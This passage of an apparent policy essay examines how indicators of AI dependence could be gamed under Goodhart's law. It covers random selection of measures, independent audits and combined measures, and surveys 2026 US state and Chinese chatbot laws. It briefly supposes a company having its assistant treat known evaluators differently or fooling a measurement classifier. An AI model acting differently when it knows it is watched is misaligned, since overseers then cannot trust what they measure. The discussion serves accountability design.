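Bevan and Hood suggest a compromise in which the process is public from the start and the details become public afterwards. A statistics office could publish ten possible measures, draw three at random at the end of the year to decide rewards and penalties, and then release everything. A company that had faked one measure would have a 30 percent chance of benefiting. The office should still collect all ten every year, because it can't detect a slow trend in a measure it collects only in some years.

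This makes cheating less profitable but also makes the rewards somewhat less fair. Two companies that behaved equally well could get different rewards because the draw favoured one of them. Honest companies would also have to wait until the end of the year to find out what counted, and Manheim notes that such delays can weaken an incentive.

### Independent checks and separate rewards

Much of the hospital data came from the organisations that the government was rating. Bevan and Hood call the lack of systematic checks an "audit hole", and suspect it may have suited ministers, who could take credit for the improvements. An auditor of AI indicators should therefore not get its budget from a minister who wants good news. Random visits would also help, because a caseworker might tell an inspector that nobody reads the claims, which the office's statistics would not show.

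Collecting the data independently costs money and intrudes on people's privacy, but it seems the most useful protection. A panel of randomly chosen adults would gain nothing from making an AI company look good, and the company couldn't have its assistant treat them differently as long as it didn't know who they were.

Using several measures helps only if the same trick won't work on all of them. Manheim gives the example of a school that tests more subjects, which achieves nothing if pupils cheat in every test. Similarly, if one classifier measures decision handoff, attachment and authority projection, a company that learned to fool it could improve all three figures at once. A better combination would be handoffs in usage records, the share of planted mistakes that caseworkers catch, and the share of claimants who say they could get a person to reconsider a decision. The AI company has most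 influence over the first, the employer over the second, and neither can easily change what claimants tell an independent survey.

People can shift their effort towards whatever is measured. A school rated only on reading and arithmetic may be tempted to cancel art lessons. Adding even a rough measure of art reduces that temptation, but teachers then lose more time to testing. Each extra measure also needs its own checks, and managers facing thirty measures may not know which to work on.

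The simplest way to protect an indicator is not to reward anyone for it, but this is hard to keep up once the indicator exists. Manheim describes a reading check for young schoolchildren in England that began as a way to find those who needed help and soon became a way to judge their schools. The same could happen to a test of adults' skills without AI if a government began ranking cities by their scores.

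But people may ignore a number that has no consequences. The eight-minute ambulance target dated from 1996, but performance jumped only after the target became a key part of the star ratings. According to *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, every country in the United Kingdom had this target, but only England added published ratings designed to affect reputations. The pressure from these ratings led English ambulance services to change their records, but it also made many of them faster.

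An early warning must have some consequences because it is meant to prompt a response, but the first could be an investigation instead of a fine. If a company's handoff rate rose sharply, auditors would look for the cause, and penalties would apply only to false reporting or to harm that the auditors confirmed. Companies would still prefer to avoid an audit, but they would have less reason to cheat than if the rise itself led to a fine.

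### What the law requires

American state legislatures considered around 100 chatbot bills in 2026 and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). Many of the new rules cover companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Tech Policy Press' *What 12 State Companion Bot Laws Demand of AI Providers* found that all 12 laws it compared require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI.

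Some laws also require reports. California requires companies to describe their crisis referrals and their procedures for suicide and self-harm (JD Supra, *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*). The first annual reports are due from July 2027, and a state office will publish some of the information. Oregon will require annual filings under a law that takes effect in January 2027 (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026). New York's law on AI companions does not require annual reports (Morrison Foerster, *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*).

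China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins says companies must assess the safety of these services and report to provincial regulators before launch, and again when a service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. But the rules don't cover workplace assistants or education platforms, according to CADE's *China introduces rules for AI companion services and emotional interaction*. They would therefore miss a bookkeeper losing her skills at work and a student who lets AI write every essay.

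As these lawyers and analysts describe them, none of these laws requires companies to publish how much people delegate to AI, how many decisions they hand over or what they can still do without it. The required reports could also be subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once it is used as a target. A company's crisis referrals might fall because fewer users were in crisis or because the company had become worse at identifying them. A Chinese company might try to delay its second safety report by dividing one service into several apps with 90,000 monthly users each, unless regulators counted them together.

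California could slightly extend a report that companies already have to write by asking them to include the number of users who repeatedly hand over important decisions to AI. But the companies would still be reporting on themselves, as the hospitals did, and the state would need its own auditors to check whether a falling number meant that people were making more of their own decisions.
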